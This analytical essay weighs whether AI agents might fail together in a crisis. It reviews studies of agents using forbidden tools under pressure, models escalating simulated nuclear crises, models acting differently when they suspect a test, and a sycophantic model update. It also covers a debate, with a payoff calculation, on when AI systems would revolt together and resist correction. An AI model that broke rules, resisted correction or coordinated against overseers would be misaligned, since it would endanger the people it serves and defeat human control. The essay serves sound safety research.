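Tests that put agents under pressure come closer to the scenario, because they make agents choose between finishing a task and obeying a rule. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models simulated jobs in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Each agent had a safe tool and a dangerous one. Its instructions said that either tool would complete the task, but that using the dangerous one was against the rules and would have serious consequences. The safe tool always returned an error, and the agent learned that it had not caused the error. The agent then received up to 12 increasingly urgent messages from increasingly senior people. The pressure came from deadlines, money, shortages, threats to replace the agent, offers of more power or hints that nobody was checking.

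The table gives the share of scenarios in which a model used the forbidden tool. For the last column, the researchers gave the tool a harmless-sounding name but kept its function and the warning.

| Model | No pressure | Under pressure | Under pressure, harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
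| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Part of the rise under pressure may come from extra chances to fail. A single use of the tool counted as a failure, and a model had one round without pressure but up to 13 rounds in all once the messages started. GPT-4o failed in 4.7% of scenarios in the first round. If it had the same chance of failing in each of 13 independent rounds, it would fail at least once in about 47% of scenarios (1 − 0.953¹³), almost exactly the measured figure. The same calculation gives 39% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which actually failed in 77.8%, so extra chances alone don't explain that model's behavior.

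The calculation is rough because an agent that refuses once in a scenario will probably refuse again. Sehwag and colleagues also found that more than 90% of GPT-4o's failures came immediately after a new message. Pressure probably matters, but the averages do not show by how much.

The results closely resemble goal misgeneralization. "Finish the task" and "finish the task within the rules" lead to the same actions as long as the permitted method works. A broken tool creates a distinguishing situation, and a crisis breaks many permitted methods at once, through closed borders, failed suppliers and offices where nobody answers. The agents were competent enough to follow the rule, since in over 99% of cases they said the dangerous tool was forbidden when the researchers asked them directly. Models from five developers also erred in the same direction, as premise 3 requires. Finishing the task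 may be as good a candidate for a widely shared proxy goal as getting good evaluations.

The main alternative explanation is that agents give in out of obedience, putting their newest instructions, from the most senior people, ahead of older ones. When Sehwag and colleagues sorted the reasons agents gave, the importance of the task was the most common, but almost all models also cited the pressure itself. This is only weak evidence, because the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that determined its choice. A version of the test in which the safe tool fails and nobody sends any messages for 13 rounds would help separate the two explanations.

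The effect of the tool's name doesn't fit either explanation well. A milder name shouldn't matter to an agent that cares only about finishing the task, and an obedient agent received the same warning under either name. Some models seem to have learned to avoid alarming words more than the harm those words describe. In a crisis, such a model might behave well only while the harmful option is clearly labeled as harmful.

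Random choice could also produce some of these figures. The overall rates barely changed across three repetitions, but a model could fail at the same rate each time while failing in different scenarios. A model that breaks the rule in the same 46% of scenarios every time has a consistent tendency in those scenarios. The skeptical case is better supported if the model has a 46% chance of breaking the rule in any given scenario.

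Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, looked for the same behavior without any urgent messages. In a preliminary test, they had agents plan trips over more than 50 steps, or with tools that sometimes failed. In both cases the agents met fewer of their constraints, and they neglected explicit requirements, such as a budget, more than common-sense ones. Jiang and Tang argue that agents under pressure knowingly break rules to get results, and that stronger reasoning speeds this up by helping them justify it. But the travel results would fit equally well if the agent had forgotten the budget after 50 steps. Repeating the budget just before the agent books would show which explanation is right.

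### Handing the decision to a person

The results of *GAIN* (Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami, 2026), a test built on ordinary office dilemmas, are more favorable to the skeptic. In one scenario, a large customer will cancel unless the company builds a custom feature, which company policy forbids. The model can follow the policy, make an exception or refer the decision to a superior. The test then adds one of five kinds of pressure, such as a private word from an executive or the promise of a bonus.

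GPT-5 referred 31.3% of decisions to a superior without added pressure, and between 54.0% and 72.0% with it, depending on the kind of pressure. When breaking the rule would earn the employee a bonus, GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and the smaller gpt-oss made an exception in at most 4% of cases, compared with 20.1% for people with work experience who answered the same questions. These models became more cautious as the pressure rose, which is the opposite of what someone who expects a crisis to make AI systems pursue the wrong goals would predict.

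By contrast, Gemma 3, Qwen-3 and Phi-4 made an exception in 68% to 76% of cases before anyone applied pressure. This is poor evidence of an unintended goal. Kawarada and colleagues deliberately wrote rules that fit the situation badly and included the business's goal in the prompt, so an exception could be the right decision. The human participants hardly agreed with one another, scoring 0.11 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

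The results may differ from PropensityBench's because agents in GAIN could refer the decision to a person, which was one of three listed options and carried no penalty. The PropensityBench agents could only keep trying, give up or break the rule. An agent's conduct in a crisis may therefore depend heavily on whether its designers gave it a person to ask.

That person also has to be free to answer. If a company's agents face 1,000 such decisions a day, at GPT-5's rates they would refer 313 to a person in normal times and 540 to 720 under pressure. The same crisis would probably bring more hard decisions and keep the supervisors busy elsewhere, much as Waymo's cars overloaded the people answering their requests during the San Francisco power cut.

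GAIN also gave each model one decision at a time, so it cannot show what an agent does after waiting an hour for a reply. A hospital could test this by running its purchasing agent through a simulated shortage in which nobody answers the phone.

### Simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes 21 war games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each of the 329 turns, both sides secretly chose from a list of actions that ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war.

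No model chose any of the eight options for backing down, even a minimal concession, in about 650 choices. The mildest action any model took was to return to its starting position, which happened in 6.9% of choices. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons (smaller ones meant for the battlefield) in 95% of the games.

GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive in games with a deadline. It was restrained in games without one and lost all four of those matches against the other models, but it won six of the eight with a deadline. On Payne's scale, where full nuclear war is 1,000, the median of its most extreme action in each game rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. Someone who had watched only the games without deadlines would have badly misjudged the model, and a developer who tests an agent only in calm conditions could make the same mistake.

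Payne's simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to represent accidents. Two of GPT-5.2's games ended in full nuclear war this way, after it had chosen a final nuclear warning in one and a wider nuclear campaign in the other. Only Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war, in one game.

Noise is a poor explanation for the missing concessions. If each choice had an independent 1% chance of being a concession, the chance of seeing none in 650 would be about 0.15%. Choices within a game influence each other, but a result this uniform still looks like a consistent tendency.

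The assigned roles could easily have produced the escalation. Payne cast the models as leaders of rival powers, gave one side a risk-tolerant leader, and decided the winner by territory and military position. In some scenarios, he told the leader that the opportunity might not come again, and models repeated this when they explained an attack. A model that never concedes may be playing a stubborn leader well. The game's setup could also explain the effect of deadlines, since a losing player with one turn left has little reason not to gamble. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's training gave it a preference for restraint which time pressure can override, but he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they came with.

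A good test would be to change the role to a leader who wants above all to end the crisis with few deaths. If the models still never conceded, obedience to their instructions would no longer explain the result.

A much larger study found less alarming results. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) had experts write 151 scenarios with real countries as the decision-makers. They put every question to eight models five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalating a conflict, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers. Threats to use them were more common, at 8% to 22%.

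The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For DeepSeek-V3.2, 78% of the nuclear answers came from questions where its runs split this way. Jensen and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that a model may decide differently in a simulated military crisis if someone rewords the prompt or runs it again.

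Payne's pairs of rival models met in six different scenarios, so a result from a single game, such as Gemini's one deliberate nuclear war, might not happen again if he replayed it. Chance is a less likely explanation for the complete absence of concessions. Payne's games also differ from the study by Jensen and colleagues, which asked models to recommend one action in a self-contained situation. Payne's players had opponents, memories and reputations to protect over as many as 40 turns.

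Jensen and colleagues also tested higher stakes directly by adding sentences that said the country's survival was in danger and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. This significantly increased the share of nuclear answers in three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. Changing which country the models advised had a larger effect. They chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect the countries' actual policies, and it again suggests that models try to act as the role requires.

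Inconsistency isn't reassuring, because a government that consults a model once gets a single answer, not an average of five. Consistency isn't reassuring either, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on these questions and also chose to use nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

Roles matter outside war games too, since companies often give their agents roles. A hospital might tell its purchasing agent to secure supplies above all else. If the agent then hoards masks in a pandemic, it is doing what the hospital asked, and the problem is goal misspecification. The hoarding still harms patients elsewhere, but the hospital can fix the problem by rewriting the instruction.

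### When a model suspects a test

All of these results come from tests, and some recent models voice a suspicion that they are in one. It is unclear how often the models in the pressure tests above did so. (One of the pressures in PropensityBench has the name "evaluation awareness", but it refers to hints that nobody is checking the agent's work.)

A model's suspicion that it is being tested could bias the evidence in either direction. A model that expects evaluators to be watching may behave better than it would in real use, in which case the measured rates of rule-breaking are too low. But a model that recognizes a war game may launch missiles because nobody will die, and then the results exaggerate the danger. Exaggeration seems more likely in Payne's games, which have invented countries and a winner, while understatement is more of a worry for GAIN, where the cautious answer is easy to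 spot.

More realistic tests would help only up to a point, because even a realistic pandemic would be unusual for an agent. If developers follow the advice to simulate emergencies, their agents will have encountered emergencies mostly in simulations. When a real one arrives, with frantic messages and suppliers that no longer exist, an agent might reasonably mistake it for another test. That mistake would do no harm if the agent behaves well in tests because it thinks it is being watched, but an agent that has learned to treat tests as games might make decisions about real patients as though nothing depended on them.

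## Whether a crisis reaches many AI systems at the same time

Suppose every hospital's AI purchasing agent would hoard masks in a pandemic. The agents would empty the suppliers' warehouses if the pandemic reached all the hospitals in the same week. But if it arrived one region at a time, the first agents to hoard would cause a local shortage while the others went on ordering normally. The skeptic says real crises are more like the second case. They arrive at different times and in different forms so, on this view, deployed systems do not all leave familiar conditions at once, and premise 3 fails.

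### How COVID-19 and the 2008 crisis spread

The first year of COVID-19 fits this objection well. Van Wyk, Moir and colleagues (2024), in *The COVID-19 pandemic in BRICS*, date the first peak in infections to February 13, 2020 in China, May in Russia, August in Brazil and September 16 in India, seven months after China's.

The disease also moved slowly within large countries. *What Is the Impact of Early and Subsequent Epidemic Characteristics* places the American hotspots in the eastern states in early 2020 and in the central states by the end of the year. In *Quantifying the spatiotemporal dynamics of the first two epidemic waves of SARS-CoV-2*, Lopes, Lan and colleagues (2026) found that the autumn wave began in the northern plains in mid-September and that its edge advanced about 20 kilometers a day on average. National infections peaked in mid-November.

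Later waves often hit different places closer together in time. India and Brazil reached their early 2022 peaks within three weeks of each other. In the United States, the summer wave of 2021 broke out in several places almost at once, and in about two months it covered roughly 90% of the area that Lopes and colleagues mapped.

There was no steady trend, however. In *Spatiotemporal analysis of COVID-19 in Japan*, Sato, Matsumoto and colleagues (2026) calculated the standard deviation of the peak week across Japan's 47 prefectures. It was about two weeks in the early waves and only 0.76 weeks in the Delta wave of 2021, when most prefectures peaked within a week or so of one another. In the next wave, the first with the Omicron variant, it rose to 4.47 weeks. The early waves support the skeptical case, and they probably matter most for the crisis scenario because deployed systems then have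 the least experience of the new conditions.

The 2008 financial crisis took even longer to spread from one industry to another. Goodman and Mance (2011), in *Employment loss and the 2007–09 recession*, give the month in which employment peaked in various parts of the American economy:

| Part of the economy | Employment peak |
|---|---|
| Construction | April 2006 |
| Temporary help | August 2006 |
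| Finance | December 2006 |
| All nonfarm employment | January 2008 |
| State and local government | August 2008 |

Mining kept adding jobs through the first half of the recession because high commodity prices made poorer deposits profitable to mine. Education and health care grew throughout the recession. Software that scored loans to builders might have faced unfamiliar conditions two years before software that planned a city's budget.

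But a sudden decline followed the slow one. In the first nine months of the recession, employment fell by only 1.2%. In September 2008, trouble in the financial system made credit scarce for almost everyone, and the economy lost an average of 712,000 jobs a month from October to March. Makers of machinery and aircraft parts, who had been hiring until then, began to cut jobs too. Employment also lags behind other changes, since firms usually lose orders or credit before they dismiss anyone. A trading or lending system would have faced the change in September itself, along with every similar system in the country.

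### What a system notices

Infection peaks are a poor guide to when a pandemic affects an AI system. A program that plans restaurant deliveries, for example, is affected when restaurants close, and governments closed them at nearly the same time in places where the disease had spread very differently.

*A year of living distantly* (Phillips, Zhang and Petherick, 2021) uses an index that scores each country's restrictions from 0 to 100. At the start of March 2020, 90% of countries scored between 0 and 25. By the end of the month, 90% scored between 45 and 95, although most had not yet recorded a COVID-19 death. India imposed a national lockdown on March 25, about 25 weeks before its first peak.

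Governments partly copied one another when imposing restrictions. Linköping University (2020) reports that its sociologists and their colleagues studied the countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. They found that decisions to impose restrictions had little or no connection with case numbers, deaths or intensive-care capacity. The number of neighboring countries that had already acted mattered more.

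This is a good reply to the objection about timing. Shah and colleagues' hypothetical scheduling assistant, which kept proposing restaurants, would have started giving bad advice in most of the world within the same few weeks. Shortages can also arrive before a disease does. A hospital with no cases may be unable to buy masks because hospitals elsewhere have bought them all.

The skeptic can still point out that countries then eased their restrictions at different times. The gap between countries at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the index widened from 17 points in early April to 30 by mid-June. The rules also took different forms. Panama, Colombia and Peru let men and women out on different days, while Bolivia and Honduras assigned days by identity card number. An assistant with a fixed assumption about when people shop would have made different errors in Lima and La Paz. March 2020 therefore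 supports the idea that many systems can leave familiar conditions at the same time, but the new conditions differed between countries and lasted for different lengths of time.

### Cascades and shared services

Christiano's version of the scenario does not need a crisis to arrive everywhere at once, because the first failures create the conditions for later ones. A little arithmetic shows why timing matters less in a cascade. Suppose that each failing system pushes R others, on average, into failing. Ten initial failures then lead to a total of

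10 × (1 + R + R² + …) = 10 ÷ (1 − R)

failures if R is below 1. That makes 20 failures if R is 0.5 and 100 if R is 0.9. If R is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the cascade can continue until it runs out of vulnerable systems or somebody stops it. Nothing in the formula depends on whether a step takes an hour or a month. A slow cascade does give people more time to lower R, though, and the effects of one failure have to last long enough to reach the next system.

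Nobody has measured R for AI agents in a crisis, but there is a documented example of a small cascade in cloud computing. On the night of October 19, 2025, a fault in Amazon's cloud service removed the internet address of a database in its Northern Virginia region. According to Amazon, engineers restored the database in just under three hours. But the service that starts new virtual servers depended on that database, and it had built up so much unfinished work that it did not recover fully until the following afternoon. Many apps and websites also failed, although nothing was wrong with their own software.

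Some shocks reach many systems at once, without spreading from one to another. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world, and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices had crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. They included computers at airlines, banks and hospitals, and many had to be repaired by hand.

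Both incidents were capability failures that began with ordinary technical faults, so they aren't evidence about proxy goals. They are relevant because AI agents depend on similar shared services. Thousands of organizations may run copies of one model, and when its developer replaces that model, all their agents change on the same day. A developer might rush out a new version during a disease outbreak, with new instructions about medical supplies. If that version hoards supplies, it will do so even in regions the outbreak has not yet reached.

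Copies are also likely to share any proxy goal the model has, much as the Waymo cars in the San Francisco power cut all followed one rule. But copies do not always act alike, because their instructions, tools and records can differ. A distinguishing situation for an agent at a hospital may be routine for one at a bank.

### What correlation does to the number of failures

Correlation leaves the average number of failures unchanged but makes very bad periods more likely. Suppose there are N systems, each of which fails in a given month with probability p. Let ρ be the correlation between any two of them, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. Each system contributes p(1 − p) to the variance of the total number of failures. Each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs adds a further ρp(1 − p). The sum is

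variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

If 1,000 systems each have a 1% chance of failing in a given month, the expected number of failures is 10, whatever the correlation ρ between them. If ρ is 0, the variance is 9.9 and the standard deviation about 3, so a month with 20 failures would be very unusual. If ρ is 0.1, the variance is 9.9 × 100.9 ≈ 999 and the standard deviation about 32. Even a correlation of 0.01, which few people would notice in a study of two systems, raises the standard deviation to about 10.

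The formula gives the spread of the distribution but not its shape. The following invented example has the same average of 10 failures a month and the same correlation of 0.1. In 99 months out of 100, each system has a 0.68% chance of failing, so about 7 of the 1,000 fail. In the remaining month, a crisis raises the chance to 32.3% and about 323 fail, far more than someone who knew only the average would be prepared for.

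In this example, the systems fail independently within any one month. They share no code and do not influence each other, and their failures are correlated only because they all meet the same crisis. A researcher who studied them only in ordinary months would find no correlation. Low correlation in normal use is therefore weak evidence about what will happen in a crisis.

The same example shows how much uneven timing can help the skeptic's case. Suppose the 1,000 systems are divided equally among ten regions and the crisis hits one region each month. If every failure ends within the month, about 32 systems fail in the affected region and 6 elsewhere, or 38 in total instead of 323. But if the failures caused by the crisis last until it has passed through all ten regions, more than 320 systems are failing at once by the tenth month, almost as many as if the crisis had hit every region at the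 same time.

Uneven timing protects people only when failures end faster than the crisis spreads. The first COVID-19 peaks in China and India were seven months apart, so an error that lasted three weeks in each country would hardly have overlapped, while one that nobody noticed for a year would have. An agent's pursuit of a proxy goal may well go unnoticed that long, because the agent keeps working smoothly and gives no error message.

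### Whether different companies' models make the same mistakes

Hospitals could try to reduce the correlation by buying agents from different companies. This helps less if those companies' models make the same mistakes, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that they often do. The paper used two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong.

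The first collection had 71 models and about 14,000 questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. The second collection had 349 models and about 12,000 questions, most of which had more options. There, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

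Models from the same company agreed more, but in the first collection accuracy mattered much more. Agreement between two models was about 2 percentage points higher if they shared a developer, and about 13 points higher if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Competing models' remaining mistakes may therefore become more alike as the models improve. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong, so a customer who bought both for diversity would have gained almost nothing. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

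This kind of agreement can affect decisions. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms that used language models to rank the same applicants, with each firm interviewing its top quarter. With 20 firms and unrelated rankings, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% received none. Some of these rejections are appropriate, since an applicant with no relevant experience should rank low at every firm. The simulation does not separate shared mistakes from shared good judgment.

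The figures on wrong answers have a similar problem, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two students who have never met may make the same tempting mistake on an exam. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that any claim that models agree too much depends on how much agreement one should expect from independent models. A baseline that ignores how hard the questions are is too low.

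Suppose that two models each get 95% of easy questions right and 45% of hard ones, and that a test contains equal numbers of both. Each model is right 70% of the time overall. Someone who knew only this would expect both to be wrong on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the questions. If the models err independently on every question, they are in fact both wrong on

½ × 0.05² + ½ × 0.55² ≈ 15%

of them. The extra 6 points come from the hard questions and require no connection between the models.

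Jo and colleagues reanalyzed both collections that Kim and colleagues had used. They fitted a formula from educational testing in which the chance of a correct answer depends on a model's ability and a question's difficulty. They treated each answer option as a separate item, so a tempting wrong option counted as difficult to reject. Most of the excess agreement shrank considerably, and some of it became slightly negative.

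That result would strongly support the skeptic if the difficulty of each question were known in advance. But Jo and colleagues had to estimate it from the models' own answers, so a mistake that all the models share looks the same as a hard question. When they analyzed only OpenAI's models, which probably have a lot in common, the correlations almost disappeared. The correlations reappeared as they added models from other companies, whose different answers showed that some of the "hard" questions were hard only for OpenAI's models. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

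For the first collection, they conclude that nobody can yet tell whether the models are nearly independent or so similar that their similarity is hidden. The evidence from the second is clearer. Its models fall into two clusters that do not match differences in accuracy or in the subjects they are good at. The clusters seem to follow the models' origins, such as a common family or contributor, so some of the shared behavior probably comes from shared development.

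This dispute matters less for the crisis scenario than for the study of AI models. If a pandemic is simply too hard for every purchasing agent to handle, the agents still fail together, as in the example where a crisis raised every system's chance of failure to 32.3%. The remedy, however, depends on the cause. Buying from several companies can reduce errors that come from a shared origin, but it does little about situations that are hard for every system.

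### When the shared data leaves something out

Models can also fail together because their training data has the same gap. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask how likely it is that several models trained on one dataset all get the same case wrong. If a certain kind of case makes up a share q of the population, the chance that a dataset of n independently drawn cases contains none of that kind is (1 − q)ⁿ.

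If a type of case makes up 1 in 10,000 examples on average, a dataset of 10,000 examples has about a 37% chance of containing none. Collecting five times as much data reduces that chance to about 0.7%. When the dataset has no such case, the models may all fail on it, and training more models on the same data will not help. Cohen and colleagues prove that the hardest problems of this sort always require more data. They also show that training several models on the same data can help when the errors come from chance events in training, if the training method meets certain conditions.

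This calculation underestimates the gap that crises leave in training data, because emergencies do not occur independently across rows of data. Ten quiet years of hospital records contain no pandemic, whether they come from 5 hospitals or 5,000. Language models have at least read about pandemics, but agents trained on similar records of ordinary purchasing would all lack practice in the same situations.

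The theorem concerns yes-or-no decisions, where models that are wrong must all make the same mistake. Purchasing agents can make different mistakes: they can order too much, order too little, or buy the wrong thing. A shared gap in their data makes them likely to fail on the same occasions, but not necessarily in the same way.

### Errors in the same direction

A forecasting study seems to offer evidence about whether models err in the same direction. For *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models from different companies, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for the probability of an event in each of 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The outcomes were already known, so Spiro could calculate each model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, with 1 meaning the event happened and 0 meaning it did not. The correlations between the errors of each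 pair of models were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, and Spiro concludes that the three behave like a single forecaster with some noise.

Those numbers are much less striking than they look, because every model's error on a question contains the same outcome. Imagine two forecasters who ignore the questions and independently pick random numbers between 0 and 1. The variance of each one's forecasts is 1/12. If half of the events happen, the variance of the outcomes is 1/4, and since both errors contain the outcome, their covariance is also 1/4. The correlation between the errors is then

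(1/4) ÷ (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75.

Two people picking random numbers would therefore produce almost exactly the error correlation Spiro found. The models did much better than random numbers, with average squared errors of 0.16 to 0.18 instead of 0.33, so their errors may still have had a common source. But a correlation of about 0.75 is not evidence of one by itself. Spiro compares it with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those come from other research, not from these 568 questions.

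The same study also found that all three models overestimated how often the events would happen, by 7, 12 and 14 percentage points on average. Because the models share this bias, it would not average out across many agents as independent errors do. A purchasing agent that overestimated the chance of a supply disruption might order too much, and so might its competitors' agents. People may have the same tendency. On questions resolved before the release of ChatGPT, human forecasters overestimated most on largely the same topics as the models (a correlation of 0.87, though across only five topics). Spiro suggests that the models learned the pattern from human writing, in which case every model trained on that writing could have it.

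Still, overestimating the chance of a disruption is a factual mistake, and an agent can make it while pursuing the intended goal. None of these studies of shared errors tested which goals the models were pursuing, so they cannot show that models from different companies share an unintended goal.

The PropensityBench tests come closer, because models from five developers used a forbidden tool when the permitted one failed. If "finish the task" is a common proxy goal, many agents might break rules in the same crisis, but their aims would depend on their tasks. A hospital's agent might hoard masks while a government's agent seized them for another region, so the two would work against each other.

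The effects of agents with conflicting goals do not necessarily cancel out. Suppose that 600 hospital agents each order one truckload of masks too many, to keep their stockrooms full, and 400 each order one too few, to save money. Total orders are only 200 truckloads too high, but 400 hospitals still run short. A supplier's agent that has learned to hold back stock until prices rise would make the shortage worse for all the hospitals, even though its goal is opposed to those of their agents.

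Agents with the same goal can also be rivals. A thousand agents each trying to fill a stockroom compete for the same masks, and that competition empties the warehouses. Premise 3 depends on whether the agents' actions push some shared quantity, such as the supply of masks or credit, in the same harmful direction. Researchers could measure this by placing agents from several companies in one simulated shortage, giving them all accurate forecasts, and recording how far each agent's orders differ from what its hospital needs.

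## Whether people could correct the failures in time

If a thousand AI purchasing agents are emptying the mask warehouses, people can still revoke their permission to place orders, buy masks by hand or deploy a fix. Premise 4 is that the harm would spread faster than these measures could contain it. Whether that is true depends partly on how quickly the failures spread and whether the systems resist correction. If the number of failing systems doubles every d days and people need T days to stop them, the number grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) in that time. If people need four weeks, that factor is 4 when failures double every two weeks and 16,384 when they double every two days.

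### Whether AI systems would police one another

The comments under Christiano's 2019 post debate resistance, though for influence-seeking systems. Christiano had argued that these systems would stop behaving well once society could no longer recover from a correlated failure. Richard Ngo objected that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police one another. He compared them to world leaders, arguing that the world might not recover if every leader launched a coup at once, but that this is unlikely unless they have some strong way to coordinate and hold one another to a deal.

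Wei Dai replied that such failures can happen without much coordination. In China's warlord era, for example, many military commanders broke away in the same period. Dai thinks that today's leaders, especially in rich democracies, hold back because a coup would gain them little. An AI system might expect to gain more, because it could seize resources during the catastrophe or people could give it more power in the hope that it would help. It might also expect people to take back its influence if it waited.

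A simple calculation, which neither of them makes, shows where they disagree. Suppose a system would gain G from a successful revolt, lose L in a failed one, and lose c anyway if it went on behaving well. If the chance of success is p, joining the revolt pays when

pG − (1 − p)L > −c, or p > (L − c) ÷ (G + L).

If G and L are both 10 and c is 0, the system needs a 50% chance of success. Ngo argues that L is large for influential systems, and raising it to 30 increases the required chance to 75%. Dai argues that c may not be zero. If G and L are both 10 and c is 4, the required chance falls to 30%.

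A crisis can also raise p. In his 2023 talk, Christiano says a lone misbehaving system is generally not a problem, because people or other AI systems would correct it. A system gains from revolting only if others join in. A war would make it harder for people to detect and fix problems, and each system that misbehaved would make success look more likely to the others.

Ngo replied to Dai that coordinating against opposition seems difficult for systems about as powerful as companies and fairly easy for systems as powerful as countries. He thought AI systems would probably cross the threshold between the two eventually if nobody solved alignment, but he was quite uncertain. In a later review, a commenter called niplav raised a related doubt. Each system has a reason to turn before the others do, but an early turn warns people and gives them a chance to act.

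When Ngo reread the post about a year later, he lowered his credence in the scenario. He complained that the post does not distinguish recoverable shocks from irrecoverable ones. He asked whether an irrecoverable failure would require AI control of armies, or only of basic infrastructure. He also asked how well AI systems would have to cooperate to stop people from targeting them one at a time.

Most of this debate does not apply to systems that merely follow a proxy goal. The mask agents need no agreement, because each one hoards for its own hospital whatever the others do. They also have no stake in preventing a catastrophe, so Ngo's reason for expecting them to police one another disappears. The warlords are only half a parallel. They broke away without a common plan, but they also fought to keep what they had taken, whereas a mask agent has no strategic reason to resist when a manager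 revokes its access to the ordering system. (A very capable planner might still resist, to keep its stockrooms full.)

Ngo's question about recovery has a different answer for these systems. If they don't defend themselves, people can recover from a shock unless the systems do irreparable damage before people stop them, or people can no longer manage without them.

### How Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts

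The University of Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, according to Wong and colleagues. But across the 24 hospitals they studied, the daily number of alerts did not rise above its usual level until the third week after the first case. If Michigan followed the same pattern, it paused the alerts within about two weeks of the first sign of trouble.

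The committee in charge of the hospital's clinical AI had the authority to take the model out of use. In a letter to a medical journal, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) call the alerts spurious and say that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Karandeep Singh, who chaired the committee, co-wrote the letter. Nobody had established that the alerts had become less accurate, but the committee could act anyway, because people can pause a tool without knowing whether it has lost its skill or has the wrong goal. This favors the skeptic, since making that diagnosis is the slow part of correcting a failure.

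People noticed this failure because it made work for them. University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* quotes Singh as saying that nurses found the level of alerts "untenable". The same model had another fault that made no extra work for staff. It missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%) in a study of 2018–2019 records at Michigan, the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) reports. (The researchers defined sepsis differently from the model's developer, which may account for some of the missed cases.) About 88% of the alerts were false even before the pandemic, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. It explains that clinicians can't judge a model's accuracy across a population because they see alerts one patient at a time. The nurses had worked with these mostly false alerts and objected when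 there were too many of them.

Visible errors don't always lead to a pause, either. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. Ignoring an alert is a correction of a sort, and it works when a tool only gives advice, but it would not stop an agent that places orders without anyone acknowledging them.

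The staff could also do without the tool. Nurses and doctors had been recognizing sepsis long before the software arrived, and they were still at work when the hospital switched it off. The model may have relied on their judgment. *When the algorithm passes the test* reports that the model identified 87% of high-risk patients overall, but only 53% when it used data from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. It had apparently learned to detect when doctors already suspected sepsis.

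### Withdrawing a language model

In April 2025, OpenAI released a faulty update to GPT-4o, a widely used language model, and withdrew it within about five days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

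This was closer to a goal failure than the sepsis alerts were. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the model "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". The goal was probably misspecified, because OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward, and users tend to rate agreeable answers highly. The tests before release had looked good, and early users seemed to like the model. Only some expert testers had felt that its behavior was slightly off.

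OpenAI's speed supports the skeptical case, especially because one company could correct the model for all ChatGPT users at once. Many agents running on the same model may share its faults, but a single fix can also reach all of them on the same day.

But going back to an earlier version of the model, the easiest remedy, wouldn't work in a crisis. OpenAI could do it because its own update had caused the problem, whereas here the cause would be a change in the world. Last month's version of the mask agent would hoard too, since it also learned its goal before the pandemic. Changing the instructions is more promising. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, goal misgeneralization is a failure that a little tuning can repair. The repair itself might therefore take hours once somebody knows what to fix, while repairing a capability failure could take much longer.

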